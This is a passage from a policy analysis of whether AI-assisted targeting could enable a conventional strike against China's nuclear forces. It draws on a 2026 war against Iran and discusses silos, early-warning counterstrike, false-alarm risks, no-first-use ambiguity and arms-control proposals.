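The loss of a third of Iran's launchers doesn't seem enough to explain such a large drop. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from FPRI, a research institute in Philadelphia, gives a better explanation. Iran kept many of its missiles in underground bases and had to bring its launchers out to fire them. Its air defenses were too weak to protect the launchers, so Israeli aircraft could hit them as they emerged and strike the tunnel entrances, which trapped the missiles still inside.

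CSIS attributes Israel's success to years of intelligence work, infiltration of the Iranian military, drones smuggled into the country and precision weapons. Its analysis does not mention AI. The campaign is therefore good evidence that conventional weapons can suppress a missile force under favorable conditions, but it provides little evidence of how much AI adds.

### Iran's launchers, 2026

The United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran from February 28, 2026, until a ceasefire on April 7. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that US forces alone had struck more than 12,300 targets by the start of April.

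Estimates of Iran's launcher losses vary widely. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports an Israeli claim that 70 percent were out of action by the sixteenth day. QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact* gives another Israeli figure from March, 60 percent of an estimated 470. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) reports that by May, US intelligence believed Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the remaining share at about 70 percent.

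| Date | Who made the estimate | Launchers left | Number, if Iran began with 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | 30–40% | 141–188 |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% | 94–118 |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% | 235 |
| Early May | US intelligence | 70–75% | 329–353 |

Much of the disagreement in April was about launchers stuck behind collapsed tunnel entrances. Israel did not count these as surviving, while the US total may have included them, according to Britzky and colleagues. If this difference in counting explains the whole gap, Iran had between 117 and 141 intact but trapped launchers.

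The increase from April to May is harder to explain. Iran was digging out its tunnels, but recovering launchers that the United States had already counted as intact in April could not raise the total. Either Iran repaired a lot of launchers in a month, or US agencies had overestimated the damage.

Even the number of launchers Iran started with is doubtful. If 120 launchers were a third of its force in June 2025, it had about 360 before that war and 240 afterward. Eight months later, the estimate was 470. Iran might have built or recovered 230 launchers in that time, but the two estimates might also cover different types of launcher, or one of them might be wrong.

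Missile counts are no more certain. President Trump said in May that Iran had 18 or 19 percent of its missiles left, while US intelligence put the share at about 70 percent. In November, US officials estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information." The US estimate spanned 1,000 missiles even after weeks of flights over Iran. A president considering a strike on China would have to rely on a forecast made without such flights.

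### Why Iran kept firing

On March 5, JINSA (2026), a US research institute, forecast that Iran could lose its ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within a few days to a week. The rate of Iranian missile attacks on Israel fell quickly after the first weekend but never reached zero, and Michael Armstrong of Brock University in Canada counted about 450 attacks in the first four weeks (Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*).

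US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 19 that Iran's ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 percent. CSIS suggests that, besides losing launchers, Iran may have been saving missiles and keeping its launchers hidden, and that the killing of its leaders may have disrupted command. If the May estimate is right, the United States and Israel cut Iran's fire by about 90 percent while permanently removing only 25 to 30 percent of its launchers.

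Tunnels were a main reason so many launchers survived. The US military had few of the heavy bombs that can destroy deeply buried bases, and it wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. It tried to seal many of the entrances instead, and targeted the bulldozers that Iran used to clear them. By early May, Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Oman Observer.

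Sealing tunnels thus gave the attackers some time but did not eliminate the missiles. In a war with China, the United States could use the heavy bombs it held back against Iran, but it would have to get bombers over the targets.

The war also used up weapons that an attack on China would need. US forces fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, leaving roughly the same number in stock. They also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten years of purchases at the usual rate. The United States might still have the 686 cruise missiles needed to fire two at each Chinese silo, but it would have few left for ships, airfields and air defenses.

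Lamson wrote in October that the attacks had severely damaged Iran's missile industry, hitting more than 40 sites that made ballistic missiles or their parts (*Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, 2026). He thought Iran could still assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from stored parts. Factories are easier to find than mobile launchers, and losing them matters in a long conventional war, but it would not stop China from firing the nuclear missiles it already has.

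In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a blogger writing as Secretary of Defense Rock (2026) compared Iran with the Scud hunt and concluded that air forces had "been here before." Iran is a better test of Long and Green's argument than Iraq was, because the attackers had prepared for years and cared a great deal about the missiles. They did far better than the coalition had in 1991, yet most of the launchers seem to have survived.

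### What AI contributed in Iran

The best-documented use of AI in the 2026 war was the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, which helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS notes that US forces were working through a target list Central Command had long kept. After the tenth day, the pace fell to 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS thinks it fell partly because crews and aircraft needed downtime, and partly because the original list was running out and new targets took time to identify and check.

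This fits the view that AI speeds up attacks on known places much more than it helps find hidden ones. Two of Britzky and colleagues' sources said that Iranian crews had succeeded in firing and then moving, which made their launchers hard to track. But no public count separates the launchers found by the software from those found by pilots, agents or human analysts, so AI may have helped more than this evidence suggests. The United States also did not yet have the satellites it hopes will track ground vehicles from 2027.

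### How different is China?

Control of the air made the biggest difference in Iran. Once Iran's air defenses failed, US aircraft could fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, instead of firing missiles at about $3.5 million each. They could also wait for launchers to appear. The Maritime Executive's *Conflict with Iran Opens a Missile Defense Gap for China* argues that China's dense and sophisticated air defenses could prevent this kind of hunting.

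China is also almost six times the size of Iran, and its western missile bases are much farther from the sea than most Iranian ones. Israel's infiltration of Iran would be hard to repeat in China, though nobody outside the two governments knows how well US intelligence has penetrated China's Rocket Force.

China is more vulnerable than Iran in some ways. It has only 132 trucks for intercontinental missiles, compared with Iran's estimated 470 launchers. Iran's crews also had conventional missiles ready to fire, and they fired most heavily in the first days, before the attacks wore them down. China keeps most of its warheads in storage in peacetime, so its crews might be least able to fire at the start of a surprise attack. Iran kept firing after the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whereas Chinese crews are supposed to wait for an order from the Central Military Commission.

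If a conventional campaign affected China's 132 trucks exactly as the 2026 war affected Iran's launchers, China would have 26 to 33 trucks able to fire during the fighting, based on Israel's April estimate, and 92 to 99 a month after the fighting stopped, based on the US estimate from May. The lower range matters more if China has to retaliate at once, and the higher one if its leaders can wait.

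Israel and the Gulf states could tolerate the missiles that Iran had left because they carried conventional explosives and defenses stopped most of them. Some Gulf states reported shooting down 80 to 90 percent of incoming missiles and drones. If China fired 30 nuclear missiles with one warhead each and defenses stopped 90 percent, three would still explode. An attack on China could therefore end in disaster even if it were as successful as the one on Iran. That risk should discourage a US president from trying, at least outside a nuclear crisis.

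### What Chinese analysts have written

Chinese military writers saw the 2026 Iran war as proof of AI's importance. In April, *PLA Daily* wrote that it was the first war in which a military had used AI throughout its operations, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. The newspaper called this a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. Yuan also sees the strikes, which killed Iran's top leaders within hours, as a demonstration of military AI.

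Other Chinese authors gave the software less credit. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science wrote that the AI could work quickly only because the United States had spent years collecting intelligence, studying Iranian routines and rehearsing. In Kuang's view, even a powerful algorithm is of little use if its information is unreliable or out of date. This account comes from Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies the PLA, in *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (Breaking Defense, 2026).

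Kuang's argument is partly reassuring for China, because missile brigades can change their routes and hiding places when a war begins. But silos, garrisons and tunnel entrances cannot move, and the United States has been watching China for years too.

Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also of the Academy of Military Science, saw a shift from fighting between forces to "systems competition," in which each side tries to break the networks that connect the other's sensors, commanders and weapons. They recommended spreading command across many places and keeping backups. Chinese technical studies have looked at how local units could keep operating after losing contact with headquarters. This is harder to arrange for nuclear units than for conventional ones, because giving local commanders the ability to fire on their own would also let them launch without permission.

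Breaking Defense also mentions researchers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering who, before the war, described a system that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to plan attacks and pass targets to weapons. Their work shows that people close to the missile force understand this kind of targeting, but not whether they think it could find China's own launchers. None of the Chinese authors in Graham's article applies the lessons of Iran to China's nuclear forces.

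Civilian and retired military commentators paid more attention to what the United States failed to achieve. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, wrote that only a full-scale bombardment or a ground invasion could remove the threat from Iran's coast (Zhou (2026), in *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war*). He was writing about drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz, so the argument applies only indirectly to nuclear launchers.

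RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) reports that analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, thought the air campaign began well but became less effective as Iranian resistance hardened. Yang Zi, the Singapore-based researcher who wrote it, expects the war to make Beijing more confident in confronting the United States. Chinese leaders could be more confident about a conventional war and still worry about their nuclear missiles, because Iran's survival did not depend on a few particular launchers surviving the first day.

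Some Chinese writers also saw a weakness in the American system. A May report from a think tank linked to the same ministry argued that as armies rely more on AI to find and strike targets, the data centers that run it become targets themselves. China could try to protect its launchers by attacking those data centers, but many are commercial, and some may be in the United States.

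## How has China responded, and has that made its forces safer?

China began building its three desert silo fields in March 2020. It has since started work on about 350 new silos, bought more missile trucks, dug new tunnels, and built satellites and radars to warn of an attack. A conventional disarming attack on China is now much harder than it was in 2019. But China also seems to be preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands, which could raise the risk of nuclear war by mistake.

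### Silos, trucks and tunnels

China used to have 18 silos for intercontinental missiles, all for the liquid-fueled DF-5, so an attacker aiming two cruise missiles at each would have needed 36. China now has 343 silos, so the attacker would need 686. The new silos are about three kilometers apart, too far for one weapon to destroy two of them. Kristensen and colleagues place all three new silo fields beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles, though this is doubtful for Yulin, the field closest to the coast.

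Silos are in known locations, so AI that is better at finding targets barely changes their chances of surviving an attack. If Chinese planners feared that AI would one day expose their hidden mobile launchers, building hundreds of silos deep inland would be a sensible precaution. But the silos offer little protection against a nuclear attack unless China launches the missiles before the incoming warheads arrive.

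The truck force has grown too. Brigades with the DF-31A used to have six launchers each and now have 12, and the number of DF-26 launchers has risen from 18 to about 300 since 2018. An attacker now has to follow twice as many trucks from each DF-31A base once they disperse, but can also destroy twice as many by hitting the base before they leave. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China also seemed to be considering putting the DF-41 on trains. A missile train could hide among ordinary freight trains, but it can't leave the tracks, so the attacker would know which lines to watch.

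Kristensen and colleagues think China could store warheads in new underground sites at its silo fields, which may reduce the need to move them long distances. China keeps most of its warheads far from its missiles, and the central store near Baoji is more than 1,000 km from Yumen. A convoy driving there at 40 km/h would need over a day, and American analysts who spotted it might conclude that China was preparing to fire. Workers finished one complex with three entrances at Hami in late 2022 and another with five in 2023. They have been tunneling at Yumen since early 2025 and had opened two entrances by March 2026.

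An attacker might try to seal these sites, as the United States did in Iran. The missiles would be intact in their silos, but the warheads for them would be trapped inside the sites. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each entrance, it would close off a site with two entrances 81 percent of the time and one with five entrances 59 percent of the time.

China's concealment has had mixed results. In April and May 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. Kristensen and colleagues saw in commercial images that the covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. They linked the work to US intelligence reports that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't open properly. The covers hid the details of the work, but outsiders could make a good guess at its purpose.

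The faulty lids also mean that counting silos can overstate China's ability to retaliate, since a missile that survives an attack can't be launched if its lid won't open. The Pentagon thinks the corruption investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos. But Xi has also removed many of the force's leaders, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would normally let the military hold nuclear warheads. Without them, China would be exposed to a surprise attack in peacetime. They consider such an attack unlikely, because a period of tension or conventional war would probably come first and give crews time to mount the warheads.

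Crews also practice what the PLA calls "survival protection". In some exercises, soldiers learn each other's jobs, so that a truck driver can also launch the missile. This helps a crew keep operating after an attack kills some of its members, whatever kind of weapon the enemy uses.

The last kind of protection matters only after launch. In July 2021, China tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 km around the world and released a hypersonic glider, which could approach from directions that US defenses don't cover well. AI could help such a glider choose turns that interceptors can't follow, or help a missile decide when to release its decoys. Getting more warheads past defenses can make up for losses on the ground. If 30 warheads survived an attack and half got through, 15 would land. If 70 percent got through, 21 would land, as many as if 42 had survived and half got through.

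### Launching before the attack lands

In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads. The Pentagon believes that China is moving to early-warning counterstrike, and Cheng considers this likely. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, and think China may want its new sensors and faster crews mainly to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without necessarily firing on warning alone.

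An early-warning counterstrike begins when a satellite detects the heat of rocket engines. A radar picks up the missiles after they rise above its horizon, and officers work out where they will land. China's leaders then decide whether to retaliate. If they decide to, the Central Military Commission sends an order and the crews fire. Cheng identifies three Chinese satellites that seem to detect launches, while the Pentagon estimated that there were five by early 2025. China also has large warning radars at five or more sites, from Xinjiang in the west to Shandong and Zhejiang on the coast.

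The table uses illustrative times to show how long the leaders might have.

| | Missile fired from the United States | Missile fired from a submarine in the western Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Satellite detects the launch and officers check it | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Radar confirms it | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Order reaches the crews and they fire | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
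| Time left to decide | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

The shorter time is close to Hans Kristensen's estimate, quoted by Cheng, that leaders would have only "a couple of minutes" to deliberate. Cunningham (2023) writes in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that members of both the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top political body, and the Central Military Commission must agree to a nuclear launch. Two minutes is hardly enough time to reach them all. China could save time by letting Xi decide alone or by giving commanders authority in advance, but Cheng doubts that Xi trusts the military enough to give commanders that authority.

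In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the crews to launch from where they were. This is the clearest public example of Chinese crews practicing a launch under attack, though it is unclear from the report on the exercise whether the missiles were nuclear. A nuclear unit could launch within five minutes only if its warheads were already mounted and it already had its orders.

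Early-warning counterstrike helps much less against conventional weapons. A cruise missile gives off little heat and flies low, so warning satellites and distant radars may miss it. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) found that PLA writers discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a job for air defense and don't connect it with nuclear retaliation. A cruise missile attack on the silos might therefore never trigger an early-warning counterstrike. If China detected such an attack and fired nuclear missiles in response, it might be breaking its no-first-use pledge.

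A hypersonic glider creates the opposite problem, because the rocket that launches it looks much like a ballistic missile to a satellite. China might mistake a few conventionally armed American gliders for the start of a nuclear attack. That risk could deter the United States from using the gliders, but only by making an accidental nuclear war more likely. The Carnegie Endowment adds that China could even mistake an American missile test for an attack.

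### Guarding against false alarms

The United States tries to prevent such mistakes by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually a satellite and a radar, to detect an attack before it retaliates. If their errors are independent, the number of double false alarms a year is roughly

$$F = 2 r_1 r_2 \tau$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the number of false alarms from each sensor in a year, and *τ* is the longest gap, in years, at which officers would still treat two alarms as the same attack. If each sensor had one serious false alarm a month and the longest gap was ten minutes, both would report the same false attack about once in 180 years.

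China has both satellites and radars to detect missiles, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't require them to agree. PLA-affiliated researchers have concentrated on software that merges data from several sensors into one result, in some cases using AI. Merging is faster and can correct for noise in any one sensor, but the officer reading the result may not be able to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile. Even if the merged system made a serious mistake only once in ten years, far less often than either sensor alone, it would give about 18 times as many false alarms as the two sensors checked separately.

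Other evidence suggests that the PLA worries more about reacting too slowly. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missing a real attack. In November 2025, the PLA's National Defense University praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command.

Some Chinese experts worry about false alarms. One argued in *PLA Daily* in 2021 that false alarms in 1980 and 1983 were reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation, and Zhou Bo warned in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom conclude that the PLA hopes to solve the problem mostly with better technology. They acknowledge that China keeps its launch rules secret, so it may have safeguards that its researchers don't write about.

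If AI-enabled surveillance makes China's trucks easier to find, early-warning counterstrike will look more attractive to Beijing. That could save its silo missiles from being lost even if most of its trucks were. But China would be relying on the same general kind of software, with the same weakness in untested situations, to decide whether an attack was real.

### Why China built so much

Explanations of the buildup divide roughly into those based on survivability and those based on politics. Zhang, who makes a detailed argument for survivability, thinks China expanded its force mainly because it feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defenses could together defeat a small one. In Zhang's account, China treated the United States almost as an ally in the 1980s and had hardly any ability to retaliate against it. After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary,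 and it decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.

Cunningham and Fravel found in 2015 that China wanted the smallest arsenal that could assure retaliation. If American weapons improve, China needs a larger arsenal to do that, so a buildup would be consistent with their finding. According to Cheng, Cunningham has since argued that China's aims are the same and only the means have changed. But Cunningham has also written that nobody outside China knows why it is modernizing its arsenal so fast.

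In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Zhao argues that military calculations matter less than Xi's belief that a larger arsenal will make the United States treat China with more respect. Mao and every leader since have valued nuclear weapons partly for the status they bring, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of China's position as a great power. Zhao restated the argument in a 2026 essay. According to Semafor's summary of the essay, Beijing believed that looking weak was encouraging American assertiveness.

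Zhao gives four reasons to doubt that US weapons caused the buildup:

- American forces have improved gradually, while China's have grown suddenly. China didn't respond on this scale when President Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002.
- Silos are a poor answer to missile defense compared with decoys or maneuvering warheads.
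- Senior Chinese experts didn't expect the buildup. Shortly before outsiders discovered the silos, they were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible.
- Chinese officials met the discovery with silence and then denial, and state media said the silos were windmills. If American weapons were to blame, China had every reason to say so.

Zhang's history answers part of the first point, because China had little reason to react to Reagan's shield when its main enemy was the Soviet Union. It doesn't explain 2002 as easily. The second point is a strong objection to blaming missile defense alone, but Zhao accepts that many silos could help prevent a disarming strike, which is the danger at issue here.

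The experts' surprise is good evidence that top leaders made the decision. It doesn't show Xi's reasons, since he may have seen military assessments that the experts hadn't. Some specialists closer to the missile force did want more silos. In 2019, researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university wrote that China needed to speed up silo construction to keep its deterrent effective. If the government feared for its missiles, it might not want to say so, which could explain the official silence.

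The two explanations make different predictions, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter:

| Evidence | If survivability is the main cause | If politics is the main cause | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Growth follows new US weapons and sensors | Growth follows worsening relations | Both happened in the same years |
| Choice of weapons | China favors tunnels, decoys and quieter submarines | China favors large forces that others can see | China has built both kinds |
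| Stopping point | Growth slows if Washington limits missile defense and counterforce | Growth continues until Washington changes its attitude to China | Washington has done neither |
| Internal records | Leaders discussed how many missiles would survive | Leaders discussed status and influence | The records are secret |

China's choice of weapons is the most useful evidence of its motives available now. Putting the silos out of range of US cruise missiles makes sense for survivability and gains China little prestige. But China is also adding liquid-fueled DF-5s and has given its old bombers a nuclear role, and neither would help it much to retaliate after an attack on the mainland. The safest reading seems to be that of Kristensen and colleagues, who think several motives probably combined, including survivability, missile defense, readiness and national prestige.

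Very little of the evidence concerns AI. If China decided the scale of its force in 2015–16, AI-enabled targeting can't have been the main reason, because Project Maven had not yet begun. Zhao says better American surveillance, especially from space, could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable, but thinks such military factors were not the main cause of the buildup. AI could still affect how far the buildup goes, which Zhang expects to depend heavily on the missile defenses and counterforce weapons Washington chooses to build.

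Silos and extra warheads would also make sense against older threats. Clearer signs that AI was changing China's plans would include decoys that give off heat and radio signals, launchers redesigned to confuse recognition software, and brigades that deliberately vary their routines in exercises.

### Does a conventional attack count as first use?

In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Chinese strategists disagree about what "first use" means when an enemy attacks China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. On a strict reading, China could respond only with conventional weapons. On a looser reading, a conventional attack that destroys nuclear missiles has the effect of a nuclear attack, so a nuclear response would not count as first use.

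Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, says that some opponents of China's no-first-use pledge worry that conventional strikes and missile defenses could together cancel out China's deterrent. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired major general, reports that opponents also think the pledge would leave China "in a very passive position" in a war over Taiwan. Pan supports the pledge and thinks most experts do too, because dropping it would draw China into an expensive arms race.

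A PLA text from 2004, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, takes a position between these two. According to Cheng, it lists situations, including conventional attacks on nuclear sites, in which China might lower its threshold for making nuclear threats. China could make such threats and still keep its pledge as long as it didn't fire. The American analyst Gregory Kulacki suspects that the passage was a bluff to discourage conventional attacks.

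In private, some Chinese officials have gone further, saying that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, Kristensen and colleagues report. The Pentagon also thinks China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. In April 2026, however, the Chinese government told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would raise its alert level under a nuclear threat and strike back after a nuclear attack, but did not mention conventional attacks.

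Cunningham and Fravel concluded that the main purpose of this ambiguity is to deter the United States from attacking China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The ambiguity is probably China's cheapest protection against AI-enabled strikes, because it works no matter how well the enemy can find launchers. If the harm to the United States from nuclear retaliation were 100 times its gain from disarming China, deterrence would need only about a 1 percent chance of retaliation, and a one-in-five chance would be 20 times that.

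The ambiguity works less well against a slow campaign, because Chinese leaders would have to decide when gradual losses had gone too far, and the attacker would have to guess that point. The threat also depends on some weapons surviving an attack, so ambiguity can't replace tunnels and silos.

A nuclear reply to a conventional attack would also be diplomatically awkward for China. Zhao (2026) explains in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a country's nuclear strategy is partly by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats. They criticize the United States on those grounds, and such a reply would open China to the same criticism.

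In 2022, Song Minghang, a master's student at East China Normal University, analyzed a hypothetical Chinese first strike on the United States and found that missile defenses would stop all but a few missiles. Song recommended keeping the no-first-use pledge, but also thought that no such pledge could be fully credible, because a country facing destruction would do whatever it needed to survive.

### When an ordinary strike looks like a disarming one

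The United States might attack China's nuclear forces without meaning to. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that conventional strikes on nuclear weapons or their command systems could push the country under attack to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. China's missile force makes such mistakes easier. The brigade at Korla in Xinjiang reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. Some sources also say crews can switch a DF-26 missile between nuclear and conventional warheads after loading it onto its truck, though Kristensen and colleagues suspect that nuclear missions need special equipment and staff.

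Two of China's large early-warning radars are in the coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Shandong, where the United States might bomb them in a war over Taiwan. The loss of radars, command links and missile trucks within a few hours could look to Chinese leaders like the start of a disarming attack.

How Chinese leaders interpreted these losses would depend partly on what they already believed. If a disarming attack would produce this pattern 90 percent of the time and an ordinary air campaign would produce it 50 percent of the time, the same losses should lead to different conclusions. Leaders who had thought there was a 5 percent chance of a disarming attack should raise their estimate to about 9 percent, and those who had started at 30 percent should raise theirs to about 44 percent. Fear of AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous by convincing Beijing beforehand that the United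 States thought it could disarm China.

China's new early-warning system adds to the targets whose loss China could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* considers the same problem for Russia, which might treat the loss of warning satellites as a sign of a coming attack and prepare to launch. Russia would probably still wait to launch until its radars confirmed the attack or were destroyed. China had no such satellites to lose when it planned to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion on its territory.

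Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. In an extract published by Russia Matters, Zhao and Li Bin call the risk of accidental escalation "real and growing". The China Story's *China's Missile Forces*, a summary of research by David Logan, finds the risks real but less acute than other analysts had feared. Logan also finds that American and Chinese strategists see the problem very differently. According to Cheng, Americans tend to assume that China mixes its forces on purpose, but many Chinese experts disagree. If the Americans are wrong, they may expect Chinese leaders to have planned for a risk those leaders have barely considered.

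China could reduce the risk of the United States hitting its nuclear missiles by mistake in a conventional war by giving them separate bases, trucks and command links. But separation would also make the nuclear launchers easier for American software to identify, and an attacker that wanted to disarm China could ignore the rest. This may be one reason for China to leave its nuclear and conventional forces mixed.

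### Proposed restraints

The two Chinese proposals to ban attacks on nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons address the right danger, but "autonomous" is hard to define. The term might cover a cruise missile that uses AI to match its camera image with a stored picture but not a bomb dropped on a launcher that AI had found, even though either weapon would destroy the launcher. A ban on attacking nuclear forces with any conventional weapon would be clearer, and inspectors wouldn't need to examine software. However, the United States would have to leave alone every Chinese missile truck that might carry a nuclear weapon, including the DF-26s that threaten its ships and bases.

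Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons doesn't restrict conventional strikes, and it has limited force even on nuclear use. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have readily disavowed the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

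Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI may be a better starting point for talks than traditional arms control. The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, while concern about AI has created some interest in cooperation. The center argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for agreements to stay relevant for years, and that commercial testing standards are easier to cite in an agreement than secret programs because they are partly public. The argument about speed is less persuasive for targeting software, since every US regional command already uses one such system, Maven. An agreement would have to cover software that the Pentagon can update at any time and does not want to show to China.

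In *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Zhao and Li (2018) urged China, Russia and the United States to start managing new technologies without waiting for political relations to improve. Chinese officials have increasingly insisted that political relations come first, and Zhao reported in 2024 that they wanted Washington to stabilize them before discussing nuclear issues.

By September 2026, Zhao saw little prospect of early arms control agreements and put more weight on what each government can do by itself, such as explaining its policies more clearly and checking whether its weapons alarm the other side more than it intends. In the 2024 paper, Zhao had also advised Beijing to work out how it wants to be reassured. That would be a useful first step on AI, because a US promise not to hunt China's nuclear launchers would be nearly impossible to verify. China might instead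 ask for limits on things it can observe, such as how many long-range conventional missiles the United States bases in Asia.

Zhang's *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) describes the leaders' planned meeting on November 19 as a possible start for trilateral arms control. Such talks could reduce the nuclear threat to China's forces. But if a treaty limited only nuclear warheads, China would have fewer nuclear weapons, and the United States could still aim just as many conventional missiles at them.
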